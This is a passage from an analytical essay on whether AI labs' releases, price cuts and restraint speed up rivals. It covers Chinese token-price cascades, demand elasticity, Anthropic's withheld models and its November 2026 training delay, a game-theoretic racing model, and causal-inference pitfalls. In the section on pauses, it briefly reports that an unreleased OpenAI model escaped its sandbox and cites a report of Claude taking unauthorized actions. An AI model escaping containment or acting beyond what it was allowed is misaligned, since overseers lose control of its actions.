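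The test also barely covers the Chinese price war. American companies account for 53 of the 62 prices, and the other nine come from DeepSeek and Alibaba, with none from Zhipu, ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent or iFlytek. Most of the prices are launch prices for new models, so a cut to an existing model's price would usually not appear. OpenAI also released GPT-4o in May 2024, at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4. A break on 1 July, the month of the cheaper GPT-4o mini, fits almost as well, with an F of 5.29. The result could therefore reflect OpenAI's decision to sell cheaper models. Only 16 of the prices date from before the break.

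Du interprets the break as a shift from prices driven by technology to prices driven by competition, but also credits technology with the exceptional efficiency gains in 2024. The price data behind both conclusions cannot separate the two causes. Du measures efficiency as a model's quality relative to its price, so if a company halves its price by giving up profit, this counts as a technical improvement.

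### Who changes prices, and how customers respond

The leading American labs rarely take part in cascades. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models changed price in 1.8 percent of weeks. When they gave heavily used models more weight, the figure was 0.9 percent for closed models and 10.5 percent for open ones. Most closed models never changed price after launch, and successors often cost about the same, as when Claude 4 Sonnet launched at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Chinese cascades therefore show that some labs respond quickly to rivals' prices, but OpenAI or Anthropic would be more likely to respond with a new model.

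To see how customers respond to price, Demirer and colleagues compared suppliers that run the same open model at different prices. For the same model on the same day, a 1 percent lower price was associated with about 1.11 percent more tokens sold. At that rate, a supplier that cuts its price by 75 percent would sell 4.7 times as many tokens and take in 16 percent more revenue.

An entire industry would gain less from cutting prices than a single supplier would. Much of a single supplier's extra business comes from others selling the same model, and those customers have no reason to move if everyone cuts. Customers may not have chosen some of these switches, because OpenRouter automatically sends many requests to cheap suppliers. Demirer and colleagues conclude that total spending probably falls in the short run when prices do. Over several years it may rise, since firms take time to find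 uses for AI.

Xiaomi's cut shows how much usage may have to rise to make up for a lower price. After a 99 percent cut, usage has to rise 100-fold to bring in the same revenue. OpenRouter customers used MiMo-V2.5 at least 11 times as much in the week to 1 June as in the week before, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (Jungco, 2026). If every customer had received the full discount and usage had risen exactly 11-fold, Xiaomi's revenue from the model would have fallen by 89 percent.

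### Less money for research, or more reason to do it

A price cut can slow research by leaving less profit to fund it. The effect depends on the cost of running the model and on whether rivals also cut their prices. In an invented example, a lab sells 100 million tokens at 24 yuan per million, then cuts the price to 6 yuan. It then sells 466 million tokens if it cuts alone, based on the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, or an assumed 200 million if rivals match the cut.

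| Cost of running the model, per million tokens | Profit before the cut | Profit if it cuts alone | Profit if rivals match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 yuan | 2,350 yuan | 2,563 yuan | 1,100 yuan |
| 4 yuan | 2,000 yuan | 932 yuan | 400 yuan |

A lab that cuts alone gains only if running the model costs less than about 1.1 yuan per million tokens. In a cascade, it loses at least half its profit in both rows. Actual costs are uncertain. KrASIA put the gross margin of DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, at over 70 percent in 2024 when its servers were running at full capacity. In *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026), an industry insider said DeepSeek's price was approaching the cost of the electricity alone.

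Extra customers also use chips that researchers could have used. Suppose a lab devotes 10 percent of its computing power to customers and the rest to research, and a price cut multiplies usage by 4.7. Customers then need 47 percent, leaving 53 percent for research. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, research slows by about 23 percent until the lab gets more chips. DeepSeek said it introduced peak-hour pricing to distribute resources better and keep its service stable, which suggests demand was straining its capacity.

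The largest labs have greatly increased their spending despite falling prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Spending on the next capability can therefore grow fast while the price of an existing one falls steeply. Investors paid for much of the labs' spending, so its growth doesn't show that cheaper tokens pay for research.

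Labs avoid much of the fall in prices by releasing more capable models. In 2025, OpenRouter customers paid a fairly steady average of about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, because they kept moving to more capable models. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. A lab that stopped improving its models would soon face rivals selling the same capability for a fraction of the price. Epoch AI argues that a company can hardly keep an advantage without improving its models, since open models that run on a home computer match the frontier within about a year. Labs face this pressure even without a cascade of price cuts, but a cascade makes an ageing model lose its value sooner.

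Smaller labs may not be able to respond by cutting prices. Zhang Junlin predicted in 2024 that the price war would eliminate some developers, and 01.AI chose not to cut its price. DeepSeek still released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so low prices did not stop its research, but it had money and chips from High-Flyer. DeepSeek's 2026 price cut came shortly before a funding round, and investors impressed by rapid growth could have supplied more money for research than the cut cost.

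Nobody has compared research budgets at companies that cut prices with those at companies that didn't. But usage data can test one part of the argument, that a rival's release takes customers away. Demirer and colleagues tracked the use of popular models on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after several successful launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Google's launch of Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed mainly to add new use. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and 20 days is too short for a large company to change supplier. But among these customers, at least, other labs lost much less business to a competitor's launch than talk of a race would suggest.

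## Anthropic's withheld models and delayed training: what restraint can test

If releases speed up rivals, withholding one should slow them down. Anthropic has held back two models and delayed training another, so its rivals' behaviour offers a possible test. An analyst can observe when rivals launched without the release, but has to estimate when they would have launched if Anthropic had gone ahead, which is the reverse of the estimate needed when a model is released.

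Withholding a model removes only some of the pressure on rivals. Customers cannot switch to a model they cannot use, and rivals cannot train on its outputs. But if rivals hear that the model exists, they still learn that its abilities are achievable. An announcement without a release can add pressure, because rivals know they are behind and cannot test the model to see by how much. They may also see a chance to sell something similar first.

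Anthropic also chooses when to hold back. If it does so when it is comfortably ahead, its rivals may already be working as fast as they can to catch up, so they would look unaffected whatever Anthropic did.

### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they compete with Anthropic for staff who care about safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

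In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on improving capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. On 4 June 2026, it urged the major labs to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to list its shares days earlier. Five days after the appeal, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

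Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race too. He thinks this is a poor trade because the safety standards Anthropic spreads in return are woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic could then give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence. Zarkesh, the former Anthropic employee, also objected to the company pushing forward. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally.

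These criticisms depend on rivals responding to Anthropic, which is harder to establish than Anthropic's own speed. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR attributed much of this to help from AI. The estimate is a reason to worry about Anthropic's pace, but it does not show that OpenAI or Google moved faster as a result.

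### The chatbot Anthropic held back in 2022

According to *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company released Claude on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Claude may have influenced the timing. Hao and Warzel (2023) reported in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. In November, OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. If the rumours prompted that order, a model Anthropic had not released helped to start the race. Anthropic's researchers had also published a paper in April 2022 on training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback, so other labs could see that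 Anthropic had a working chat model.

Holding Claude back may still have delayed the wider response. ChatGPT led Google to reassign staff within weeks. If a public Claude had alarmed Google just as much in the spring of 2022, Google would have started reassigning staff up to eight months earlier. The delay may have been shorter, because Anthropic was a small, little-known company and its chatbot might have attracted far less attention.

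Anthropic's restraint may therefore have delayed the race by several months, or news of its model may have led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT sooner. OpenAI's launch is consistent with both explanations. In either case, the restraint could affect the race only until another lab released a chatbot.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use the model to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much it helped in practice with discovering them.

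Rivals knew about Mythos because Anthropic announced it, but their launches did not noticeably speed up or slow down. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 49 days after GPT-5.4; its previous two gaps had been 56 and 28 days. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, 89 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro; its previous gap had been 93 days. OpenAI almost certainly trained GPT-5.5 before it heard about Mythos, so only the launch date could have been a response.

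Hacking ability would make a better measure than launch dates. A rival that kept to the earlier trend would have matched Mythos around November 2026. One that matched it sooner might have been reacting to the announcement, or might have been working on a similar model all along. An outsider would need the rival's internal test results from before April to tell which.

Even a clear speed-up would not show what a full release would have done. Anthropic restricted Mythos to prevent misuse, but by announcing it, the company still showed competitors what was possible. A fair comparison would need a similar model that Anthropic had kept secret and another it had released immediately.

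A withdrawal that Anthropic did not choose would be a cleaner test, because its timing would depend less on how far ahead the company was. One may have happened in June 2026, when the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). But the government then restricted OpenAI's models too, so if OpenAI slowed down that month, it could have been responding to the government rather than to weaker competition.

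### The delay announced in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety and security measures caught up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

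Outsiders don't know how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the true delay is less than six weeks, and rivals have less restraint to respond to. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) ("Two AI giants call for slower AI development on the same day") reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related projects, which suggests that the company did give up something.

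OpenAI, the other giant in Yicai's headline, proposed limits on AI capabilities that would rise as safety techniques improved. It published this on the same day as Amodei's essay, so it had probably prepared the proposal beforehand. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluating its strongest model in September, which hurt its competitive position.

OpenAI's earlier pause makes the effect of Anthropic's delay very hard to isolate. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If OpenAI launches little in early 2027,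 the cause may be its own pauses. OpenAI's slowdown could also have influenced Anthropic by giving it less to lose by waiting.

Rivals had also promised to be more careful before they heard about the delay. Altman backed Amodei's first call for slower development in September and accepted that a shift towards safety would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh add that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported the call.

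Restraint could still influence rivals that carry on at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leading firm eventually pauses while the follower races until it catches up. Both firms are cooperating, but the leader's restraint would show in the follower's behaviour only once the two were level.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. A lab that is about to lose its lead should become less valuable, so investors did not seem to expect rivals to benefit much from the delay. But the newly listed shares were volatile, and other news or a general rebound could account for much of the rise.

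### Two to three days

Amodei described a six-week delay as very substantial, given how close together the American labs are. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a median estimate that the delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive only 2 to 3 days later.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic stops only the pretraining run and continues its other research. Researchers can then spend the six weeks improving their methods, so the January run starts with better methods than a November run would have. With a delay of 2 to 3 days out of 42, the lab would make up about 94 percent of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

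The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because it would apply to every new frontier model, and the lab's researchers would have to work without their best AI assistant during each wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
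|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that even the longer wait achieves little because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he sees as an optimistic assumption, that the critical stretch of progress takes six more generations of Claude, and the waits would then total only 84 days.

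All these figures come from a model of how AI research might speed itself up, and Lifland stresses that his are medians of wide distributions. Nobody has measured these delays. A single arrival date is also not enough to separate the time Anthropic loses from any change in its rivals' pace.

### How rivals respond in Gan's model

Gan models the rivals' response explicitly. Three equal labs each choose a fixed share of computing power for capability research. They compete for a commercial prize, and a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the resulting danger, so all three race, each putting 50 percent of its computing power into capability research.

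Gan then holds one lab to a lower share and calculates what the other two would do. The finishing times in this table follow from Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff.

| Restrained lab's research share | When it finishes | Each rival's research share | When the rivals finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 18 months | 50% | 18 months |
| 10% | 28.2 months | 46% | 18.5 months |
| 5% | 33.1 months | 44% | 18.7 months |
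| 0.06% | 69 months | 35% | 20.1 months |

A lab that almost abandons capability research finishes 51 months later but delays its rivals by only about two months. The rivals slow down because, with one competitor nearly out of the contest, each is more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three labs had to follow the same rule.

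Milder restraint may have no effect or may backfire. At Gan's baseline values, rivals do not react when one lab slows down very slightly. If the prize were smaller relative to what the labs would be worth without it, rivals would speed up in response. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, does not slow the race in Gan's model because it requires safety controls but sets no limit on speed.

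In Gan's model, labs fix their research shares for the whole takeoff, so the results do not translate directly into the effect of a six-week delay. The results are also illustrative calculations, not estimates from real labs' behaviour. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put 50 percent of their computing power into research, and the rivals' response depends on that choice. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, supports the premise that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, but it does not show that a company would ease off when a competitor waits.

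### What to record in 2027

Researchers could learn more from Anthropic's delay if labs or their evaluators preserved the right information now, before anyone knows how rivals will behave.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| When rivals had planned, before 30 November, to start training runs and launch models | Estimates what they would have done without the news |
| When those runs start and those models launch | Shows whether the plans changed |
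| Rivals' computing power and staff in capability research, month by month | Shows a change in effort before any launch |
| When Anthropic resumes pretraining, and how it used its chips until then | Shows how much it held back |
| Rivals' scores on a fixed set of internal tests | Dates capabilities without waiting for a release |

Outsiders have none of this information. Amodei wants every frontier company to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators could keep rivals' plans confidential and publish only how far the dates moved.

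OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has already published one useful data series, a graph of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. It shows rapid acceleration over the past year or so, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Pachocki warns that such figures are hard to compare between labs and miss progress made outside pretraining. The difficulty of comparing labs matters less when tracking only one. If OpenAI kept updating the graph, readers could see whether its progress slowed after November. Pachocki also proposes using the measure to limit development, but Larsen and colleagues point out that labs could then game it.

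A rival could respond within days by postponing a finished model, so launch dates might move in December or January. If it instead delayed its next training run, the public might not see the difference until the second half of 2027. By then, the rival would have had many other reasons to change its plans.

Even with perfect records, one episode provides very little statistical power. The five gaps between OpenAI's launches in 2025 averaged 63 days, with a standard deviation of 40.6 days. Suppose Anthropic's restraint delays OpenAI's next launch by 14 days. A single gap would have to be about 80 days longer than average to stand out from that variation. A study would need about 66 such episodes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 14-day delay, and more than 1,400 for a three-day delay. Adding Google and xAI would provide less information than two more independent episodes would, because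 all three companies heard the same announcement and followed the same safety incidents.

The 14-day waits could eventually supply more episodes, provided Anthropic announces when each one begins. Because a fixed rule sets their length, Anthropic could not extend them when it was ahead or shorten them when it was behind. Anthropic released five comparable models between January and mid-June 2026. If each had triggered a wait, it would take about six years at that rate to collect 66 waits.

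## What the cases can and cannot show about cause

In the seven cases, some responses came within hours and others took months. Almost all have at least one plausible explanation besides the rival's release.

| Case | Measurement | Speed of the response | Main rival explanation | Kind of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches, 2022 to 2025 | Gaps between release dates | Within a week, if at all | Chance and shared seasons | Launch |
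| GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3 | A reported change of launch date | 23 days | OpenAI had already planned to launch then | Launch |
| Google after ChatGPT | Staff reassignments and a merger | Weeks for staff, five months for the merger | Google needed to pool its computing power anyway | Launch, and possibly capability |
| DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 | Share prices | A day to a week | Other market news | Neither directly |
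| Thirty release dates | Government bond yields | From two or three weeks before the release | Other economic news | Neither directly |
| Chinese price cuts | Prices per token | Hours to weeks | Falling costs and a cloud price war | Neither directly |
| Anthropic's restraint | Rivals' launches and forecasts of delay | No clear change so far | Rivals' own pauses | Launch and capability |

### From a release to faster progress

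The argument that releases speed up AI development needs four premises:

1. The release was news, so rivals learned something from it that they had not expected.
2. Rivals responded to it.
3. The response changed their work and not only its timing.
4. Total progress rose as a result.

Some releases were clearly news to investors and rivals. Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value after R1 was released. Managers at Google dropped other projects after ChatGPT came out, and managers at OpenAI did the same after Gemini 3.

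There is also fairly good evidence that rivals responded. Google moved staff within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and in May 2024 Chinese companies set prices at or below those their competitors had just announced. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker because it comes from unnamed insiders. The clustering of launches in 2025 adds little evidence, since chance could easily have produced it.

It is much less certain that these responses changed the labs' work. OpenAI already had GPT-5.2, Google already had LaMDA, and a price cut applies to a model that already exists. Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind is the best candidate for a response that sped up a later model, but Google had reasons for the merger apart from ChatGPT.

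None of the cases shows that total progress rose. Google and OpenAI moved people off other work, which presumably slowed down. A follower can also speed up for years without advancing the frontier. If a lab is four months behind the leader and starts working 10 percent faster, it closes the gap by a tenth of a month each month and takes 40 months to catch up. Until then, the best model in the world is no better than it would have been, unless the leader sees the follower approaching and speeds up too.

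The probability that all four premises hold is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the previous ones. With illustrative values of 95, 85, 50 and 40 percent, the result is only 16 percent. Even if one of the premises is false, releases could still speed up the field in another way, for instance by attracting investment to every lab at once.

### Common causes

If an analyst ignores a common cause, such as new chips, and simply compares what a lab does with and without a rival's release, the result is

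estimate = true effect + (effect of the common cause) × Cov(release, cause) / Var(release).

The covariance, Cov(release, cause), measures how much releases and the common cause tend to occur together. The variance, Var(release), measures how much releases vary from month to month.

Suppose an analyst follows a lab for 40 months. Each month, the analyst records whether a rival released a strong model and how many days ahead of schedule the lab finished its own next model. New chips arrive in 20 of the months and bring the lab's next model forward by 40 days. A rival's release brings it forward by 5 days. The rival benefits from the chips too, so it releases a model in 15 of the 20 months with new chips and in only 5 of the other 20.

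Count a release as 1 and no release as 0, and do the same for the chips. Releases occur in half of the months, so their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A release and new chips coincide in 15 of 40 months, or 0.375 of them, when the figure would be 0.25 if they were unrelated. The covariance is the difference, 0.125. The analyst's estimate is therefore

5 + 40 × 0.125 / 0.25 = 25 days,

which is five times the true effect. If the release had no effect at all, the estimate would still be 20 days. The error can also go the other way. If the rival were busy training whenever new chips arrived, and released models mostly in the other months, the covariance would be −0.125 and the estimate −15 days, so a real speed-up would look like a delay.

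The analyst can solve this by comparing months with similar conditions. Among months with new chips, the lab finishes 45 days early after a release and 40 days early otherwise, which gives the correct difference of 5 days. But this only works for causes the analyst can observe. Chipmakers announce new chips, whereas a promising idea may spread among researchers at several labs without outsiders noticing.

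Holidays are an obvious common cause of studios' release dates. *Seasonality and Competition in Time* (Einav, 2002) points out that the seasonal pattern of cinema sales combines changes in demand with changes in the quality of the films that studios choose to release, so treating the whole pattern as demand would misstate the value of a holiday weekend. *Not All Rivals Look Alike* (Einav, 2010) found that releases were too clustered around big holiday weekends, and that studios would earn more if they moved some releases by one or two weeks.

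AI launches could bunch for the same reason, so a cluster like the one in November 2025 could occur even if labs would rather avoid each other's launch dates than race.

### Anticipation

If news of a model leaks, a rival may respond before the release. Suppose a lab hears in September that a competitor will launch in November, and immediately starts working 10 percent faster. A study that compares the eight weeks after the launch with the eight weeks before it will find no change, because the lab was working at the faster pace in both periods. Starting the comparison in the summer would fix this, but would also include more unrelated events.

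Final release dates can hide how rivals responded to each other. In 1992 Columbia Pictures moved *A Few Good Men* from 18 December to 11 December, the day Twentieth Century Fox was due to release *Hoffa*. Both films starred Jack Nicholson, and Fox moved *Hoffa* to 25 December. The final dates show only that the films came out two weeks apart. Analysts can tell what happened because studios announce release dates in advance, which AI labs seldom do.

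### The reflection problem

Even without a common cause, influence between labs is hard to measure when it runs both ways. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, but does not know how mirrors work, cannot tell which causes the other to move.

Suppose two labs each have their own reasons to vary how much effort they put into research, and each adds 0.3 units of effort for every unit its rival adds. Let a and b be their efforts, and let A and B be the parts that come from their own reasons:

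a = A + 0.3b and b = B + 0.3a.

If A and B are unrelated and vary equally, an analyst who fits a line to the two labs' efforts will get a slope of

2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55.

The true response is 0.3. The estimate is almost twice that because b already includes the second lab's response to the first. Two labs that ignored each other could produce the same slope if they shared a cause that varied about 1.2 times as much as each lab's own reasons. More data of the same kind would not help tell these situations apart.

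Economists had much better data on the pharmaceutical industry, often cited as a prime example of racing. For *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) obtained more than 17 years of internal records from ten large drug companies. With spending and results for individual research programmes, they could compare companies working on the same kind of drug.

The companies' investments were only weakly correlated, and the correlation disappeared once Cockburn and Henderson accounted for changes in scientific opportunity. They also found no correlation between companies in changes in investment or in its unexpected part, which they called "news". If companies had been responding in kind to each other's spending, a correlation should have appeared in these two measures.

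A company's own research did, however, tend to be more productive when its competitors got good research results. Cockburn and Henderson interpret this as evidence that knowledge spreads between companies, because in a pure winner-take-all race a rival's success should leave less for everyone else to find. For AI, this would favour the idea that releases help rivals by showing what is feasible over the idea that they frighten rivals into spending more.

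The comparison with AI labs is limited because the study covers the search for promising drugs and leaves out clinical development, which is closer to turning a model into a product. Each company's investment also changed slowly from year to year, whereas an AI lab can move computing power between projects in days. Cockburn and Henderson acknowledge that their results cannot rule out strategic behaviour, because so many patterns are consistent with some theory of it. Still, the study is a warning that much of an apparent race can disappear once somebody obtains the companies' own records.

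### Memorable episodes

ChatGPT, R1 and Gemini 3 are well known partly because of what rivals did afterwards. Few people remember what Google did after Claude 2.1 or what OpenAI did after Grok 1.5. Researchers who study only famous episodes will overestimate the average effect of a release.

Andrews and Farboodi list 31 launches, and three rival labs could have responded to each, which makes 93 pairs of a launch and a rival. If the labs ignored each other and each pair had a 5 percent chance of producing a striking sequence of events by luck, there would still be about five such sequences.

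Journalists are also more likely to hear about some responses than others. A "code red" memo goes to thousands of employees and leaks easily, while a decision to postpone a model because a competitor's is better may involve only a handful of managers and never be reported. The public record therefore probably contains too many cases of labs hurrying and too few of labs waiting or doing nothing.

A better approach is to choose the releases by a fixed rule and then record what every rival did over the same length of time after each one. The studies of bond yields do this for investors' responses, but nobody has done it for the labs' research.

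### Did rivalry cause the speed-up of 2024?

If releases speed up the whole field, progress should have accelerated as competition grew, and it did. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the record scores on its capability index from December 2021 to December 2025. The line fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024, where the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase of about 90 percent.

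Between the bend and the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the index rose about 11.5 points more than it would have at the old pace. Labs could not have produced most of that extra rise by launching finished models sooner. If they had been holding every model for six months before launch and then stopped waiting altogether, the index would have made a one-time gain of about 4 points at the old pace. The rest has to be real improvement in capability, or at least in what the benchmarks measure.

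The 8 April date is much less certain than it looks. The estimate is based on only 17 record-setting models, and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. On a separate benchmark that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, the best estimate for the date was October 2024 and the speed-up was 40 percent. The bend could therefore have followed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 or Claude 3, and a researcher could present any of them as the trigger.

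Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, after the interval estimated for the bend had ended. The estimated bend may come before the release because the fitted line could bend but not jump. When scores jump, such a line fits best if it starts to rise more steeply some time before the jump.

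A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), avoids this problem. It compared eight kinds of trend on four measures of capability. On three of them, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result also held when Epoch AI filled in the scores between record-setting models, so that more frequent launches would not look like faster progress.

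Rivalry could still have spread the new method. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could also reason at length, came out after 165 days. Rivals had taken 352 days to overtake GPT-4. The shorter delay fits the possibility that o1-preview showed competitors which approach to pursue, but it also fits the possibility that several labs were already working on the same idea and OpenAI finished first. Knowing when DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic began their reasoning projects would settle much of this, since work that began before September 2024 cannot have been a response to the release of o1-preview.

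Within the same few months, labs also gave their models more computing power to answer questions and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. These changes are common causes in the sense of the formula above, and they happened too close together for a trend line to separate their effects from one another, let alone from the effects of rivalry.

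The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that labs had not focused their training on such restricted tasks. Competition may therefore have pushed labs to improve fastest on the mathematics and programming scores that customers and journalists compare. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

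### Did rivalry cause Anthropic's speed-up?

Anthropic's benchmark progress sped up again after October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that already includes most of the gains from reasoning models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

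METR tentatively guesses that AI help accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled, everything else, including rivalry, would then have added about a fifth of the old pace. But rivalry's total effect could be larger, because fear of falling behind may have led Anthropic to build better AI research assistants and give its researchers more of them.

Computing power is another place where rivalry could enter. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but labs also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half once one counts the growth in computing power for research. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

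(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Suppose AI doubles the amount of research labour. Progress then becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the lab also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast, so AI alone accounts for 46 percent of the increase.

Tadepalli explains the extra compute by arguing that when AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a lab gains more from buying chips to test them. Competition with rivals, which plays no part in this explanation, could also increase spending. Monthly figures might distinguish the two, because spending would rise after improvements in Anthropic's own models if Tadepalli's explanation is right, and after strong releases by other labs if competition is the cause.

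A general race should also have sped up other labs. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Neither explanation depends on how labs respond to each other.

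Unreleased models complicate the comparison further. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included, and METR had access to those only at Anthropic. OpenAI and Google may have sped up just as much without outsiders being able to tell.

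Anthropic seems to believe that information can speed up rivals. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has commercial reasons to say this about its secrets, and a rival would presumably learn far more from the redacted material than from a product launch. But if Anthropic is right, the details of how a model was made speed up rivals more than the news that it exists.

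### Comparisons that would say more

The best available improvement is to compare releases that differ in how strongly rivals should respond. For example, if labs react to news, they should change their plans more after an unexpected release than after an expected one. A common cause such as new chips would be present in both groups. Researchers could measure the surprise using forecasts or share prices from before the release. However, surprising models are often also better models, and an unexpected technical advance may already be spreading to other labs when the first lab releases its model.

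Researchers could also compare large leads with small ones. Epoch AI's index roughly measures how far each model was ahead of the best model another lab had released.

| Release | Score | Best model from another lab | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 142.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 134.1 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 154.0 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 3.7 |
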